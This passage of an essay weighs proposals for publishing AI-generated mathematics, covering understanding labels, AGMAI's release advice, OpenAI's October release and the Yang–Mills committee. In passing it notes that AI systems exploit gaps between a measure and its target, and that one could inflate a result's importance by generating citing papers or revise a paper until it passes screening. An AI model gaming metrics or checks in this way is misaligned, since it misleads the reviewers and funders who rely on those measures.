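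With a million papers a year, few authors would ever face such questions, but a journal could question a random sample of authors. If it sampled 100 papers labelled as understood and their authors could all explain the results, the share of false labels would probably be below 3%. Some authors might cheat by rehearsing an AI-written explanation, and Zhu and colleagues warn that rehearsed answers can pass for understanding in tests. Others might truthfully say that nobody understands their result and make no effort to change that. Labels would therefore make it easier to measure the share of results that are understood, but would do little to raise it.

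Authors would also have to declare when an argument relies on a result that nobody understands. Mathematicians have long done something similar by writing that a theorem holds "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". They no longer need that assumption, but under this rule they would instead note that nobody can yet fully explain the proof of the hypothesis.

Software could trace such dependence through Lean code. In ordinary papers, authors could avoid the declaration by citing a newer, more readable paper that itself relies on the unexplained result. Declarations might also become so common that readers ignored them, because every result that depends on an unexplained lemma would need one. This rule, too, mostly records the problem, though it might slow the fall in the share of results that people understand if authors avoided declarations by choosing results they could explain.

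Heidari and Mohseni also want funders to pay for turning verified results into understood ones, and universities to give credit for this work. The cost might be manageable for OpenAI's October release. Kogler and his colleague spent ten days on one proof. If each of the 372 groups of results took two people that long, the whole release would occupy about 34 researchers for a year and cost about $7 million, assuming $200,000 per researcher. NPR estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes solution alone would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's prices.

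However, money cannot quickly produce enough specialists. If a company released this much every week, keeping up would take nearly 1,800 researchers. Some grant-holders might also use AI to write surveys that nobody learns from. Funders could guard against this with oral examinations like those Heidari and Mohseni recommend for doctoral students. Even with these problems, paying people to study results would directly slow the fall in the share of results that people understand.

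The remaining rule ranks results for this work by how much harm their failure would do, how much depends on them, and how much they influence what people pursue. Funders could enforce this ranking, but an AI system could make a result look important by producing hundreds of others that cite it, so funders would need to give less weight to citations from the same company.

If people can study only 20 of 10,000 machine-produced results, they will understand at most 0.2% of them, whichever 20 they choose. Ranking the results can still help them understand a much larger share when each result is weighted by how often other results use it. If the 20 they choose account for 60% of all such uses, understanding them brings the weighted share to 60%.

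Heidari and Mohseni's list omits new ideas. The 7/8 theorem would rank near the bottom, because nobody needs it and little harm would follow if it were false. The omission is odd, since they measure scientific progress by what people come to understand. A funder could make up for it by reserving part of the budget for results that specialists find surprising.

### An exception for emergencies

Heidari and Mohseni's rules already allow doctors to use unexplained drugs. They make an exception for research so urgent that the researchers themselves should skip the work of understanding. In a deadly epidemic, for example, scientists might let AI systems run and interpret all the vaccine experiments because more people would die if the scientists took the time to follow each one.

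Heidari and Mohseni would allow this only if the stakes are exceptional and the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, agree to it through a democratic process. Researchers must also disclose what they did, and the results get priority for later study. People still decide which questions to pursue and what the findings mean for human ends. Health officials, for instance, would decide whether to use the vaccine, even if an AI system had interpreted the data.

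A democratic decision could take longer than the emergency allows, unless a legislature sets the rules beforehand. Companies would also be tempted to call ordinary research urgent, especially if their competitors did. A public funder could refuse to pay for such research, but a company with its own money could go ahead. While the exception lasted, the understood share would fall faster, and people might lose interest in the explanations once the emergency was over. Heidari and Mohseni reply that people will sometimes put speed before understanding anyway, and that it is better to do so openly.

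### Publishing only what someone can explain

Under Tao's rule, authors would have to show that they can explain a result before they publish it. Tao warns that AI systems are unusually good at exploiting the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. The number of published theorems may then be a poor measure of how much mathematics people understand.

If everyone followed Tao's rule, it would do more than any of Heidari and Mohseni's rules to stop the understood share from falling, because output could grow no faster than people's ability to explain it. But journals can enforce the rule only on authors who want to publish in them. If people also used unexplained results that companies put online, the understood share could still fall close to zero.

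A company could satisfy the rule by paying a specialist to learn a proof and give the talk. This would be a good outcome if the specialist came to understand the proof and didn't just memorise a script. The rule also delays results that are useful before anyone can explain them. If Alpöge had waited until he could explain the Riemann proof, mathematicians would still be assuming the hypothesis in their theorems.

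Tao also suggests that journals could automatically screen out papers with inadequate verification, missing credits or incoherent writing, though he expects this to be controversial. Screening would leave experts more time for both aims, but an AI system could revise a paper until it passed. Tao thinks journals still need human referees.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is less strict. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University, the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Under the declaration, human authors disclose the tools they used and take full responsibility for the correctness of their results and citations. The declaration also calls on professional organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, not accept press releases as a substitute, and hold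 results from automated tools to standards that address the risks of those tools. These standards might include formal verification and human descriptions of the central arguments.

Formal verification checks that a result is correct, while human descriptions help people understand it. But describing the central argument takes less understanding than answering an audience's questions about it, and an author could sign a description that an AI model wrote. Journals could adopt both as standards, though according to the declaration, mathematicians have no comparable influence over companies' decisions.

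In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that OpenAI's ten results in August followed the declaration's wording but not its purpose. The company supplied Lean proofs and did not claim human authorship, but it named none of the people who helped prepare the manuscripts, so readers with questions had nobody to ask. Collas calls responsibility for correctness "the cheap half" of the work, because machines can now take it on. The other half is reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and turning it into something others can build on, which takes people years. Yates proposes that journals also ask about this half, with authors explaining what is new and reviewers judging whether a result deepens understanding.

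### The advisory group's recommendations

On 21 September 2026, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) announced that a new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached several researchers about an external advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group of nine at the Institute for Advanced Study, including Gowers, Hairer and Vakil. AGMAI's members take no payment for this work and have no power over any company's decisions. They asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results, and more than 600 replied.

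AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It then gives separate advice for papers that a human understands and those that nobody does. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it follows the usual customs by posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it.

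Unlike Tao, AGMAI recommends that the company release a paper as soon as possible, even if nobody understands it. Before release, the company should search the literature for related ideas and credit them, and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper. It should put the paper in an archive that no AI company controls, along with the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, and the time and money spent.

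The company should also formalise the proof as far as possible, and AGMAI suggests including data that links the written argument to the Lean code. Someone checking the paper could then see where the two differ, as Hansen's team did for Navier–Stokes, and someone trying to understand it could find the lines of code for a puzzling step.

AGMAI also recommends that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and report how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. People could use these numbers to work out how often a system succeeds, but not how many of its published proofs are wrong. Outsiders cannot easily verify the numbers, and a company could improve its apparent record by deciding that the problems its model failed to solve were not of comparable difficulty.

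To make sure people understand the results, AGMAI proposes that companies help pay for the work. Existing non-profit institutions would decide who gets the money, so companies could not direct what people study. Each company's contribution would depend on how important and complex its results are. A company that wanted to pay less would have to play down its results, which would be awkward after announcing them as breakthroughs.

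Without that payment, the advice could perversely let a company prepare a paper on its own results faster if nobody there understands them. A company with a mathematician who understands the paper is supposed to wait for that person to prepare it and answer for it, while a company without one can have models do most of the preparation.

### The October release

OpenAI followed some of this advice when it released its 722 manuscripts a week later. It disclosed roughly how many problems its model had tried and supplied many Lean proofs, but it gave prompts for very few results. According to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express, OpenAI published the papers in a GitHub repository, with procedures for revising and citing them. AGMAI had asked instead for an archive outside the companies' control.

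The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected the next day. It called the release of so many files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). A boycott might make such releases less attractive to OpenAI, but if mathematicians also refused to study the papers, the share that people understand would fall faster.

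Releasing all the results at once is better for estimating an error rate than for understanding. Anyone can draw a random sample from a complete list, whereas a company that publishes a few results at a time can start with the ones it trusts most. A slower release with good explanations would be more useful for understanding, since people cannot absorb hundreds of proofs at once. Heidari and Mohseni also say that releasing results faster than a community can examine them makes understanding harder.

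Still, the complete list helps estimate an error rate only if someone draws a random sample from it. Heidari and Mohseni's four rules, the Leiden Declaration and AGMAI's advice on the initial release do not include a random audit. A company could pay for one as part of its support for mathematicians, but outsiders would have to choose which results to audit.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's work on two of them immediately so that experts could begin to study what the results meant. It withheld the third, the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, while five physicists led by David Gross examined it. According to Hindustan Times, they said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

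There is a good argument for checking a proof before releasing it. If a hundred specialists each spent a week on a proof that turned out to be wrong, they would lose about two years of work in total. Five people could prevent this by finding the error first.

By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had strong evidence that the Yang–Mills proof was correct. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a critical physics blog, quotes the company as saying that its model wrote the proof on 9 September and that it finished the Lean version on 16 October, ten days before the announcement. The main remaining question was whether the formal statement matched the problem, and people could check that without the 1,147 pages. AGMAI called for the details to be made public immediately, but OpenAI did not have to comply.

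On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and they published about a million lines of it. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which they continued to withhold. Their check served correctness, but withholding the written proof did not help people understand it.

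The next day, outsiders were disputing what the code proved. The official description of the problem excludes proofs of "weak existence" unless they also establish certain properties of the theory. For example, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that gets closer and closer to some number, and mathematicians can prove that this number exists without knowing much about it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the same blog, argues that OpenAI proved only this kind of existence for Yang–Mills theory. The committee had judged that the proof solved the existence part of the problem. Settling the question requires understanding the problem and the formal statement, but not the whole proof. Outsiders could join in only once they had the code.

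Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into their own explanations of the proof. The committee released the written proof about a month after OpenAI's announcement. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* says the physicists had planned to work through the text and explain it themselves. A finished explanation would have helped people understand the proof, but five people were unlikely to produce one faster than everyone who was interested could.

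*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the blog, reports the committee's defence that the physicists had not asked for the proof and felt responsible for checking such an important claim before distributing it. They compared themselves to moderators who screen papers for an online archive. A reply on the blog points out that moderators do not publish a paper's title and summary while withholding the paper. OpenAI could instead have released the text on 26 October, labelled as a proof that nobody yet understood, while the committee checked the formal statement.
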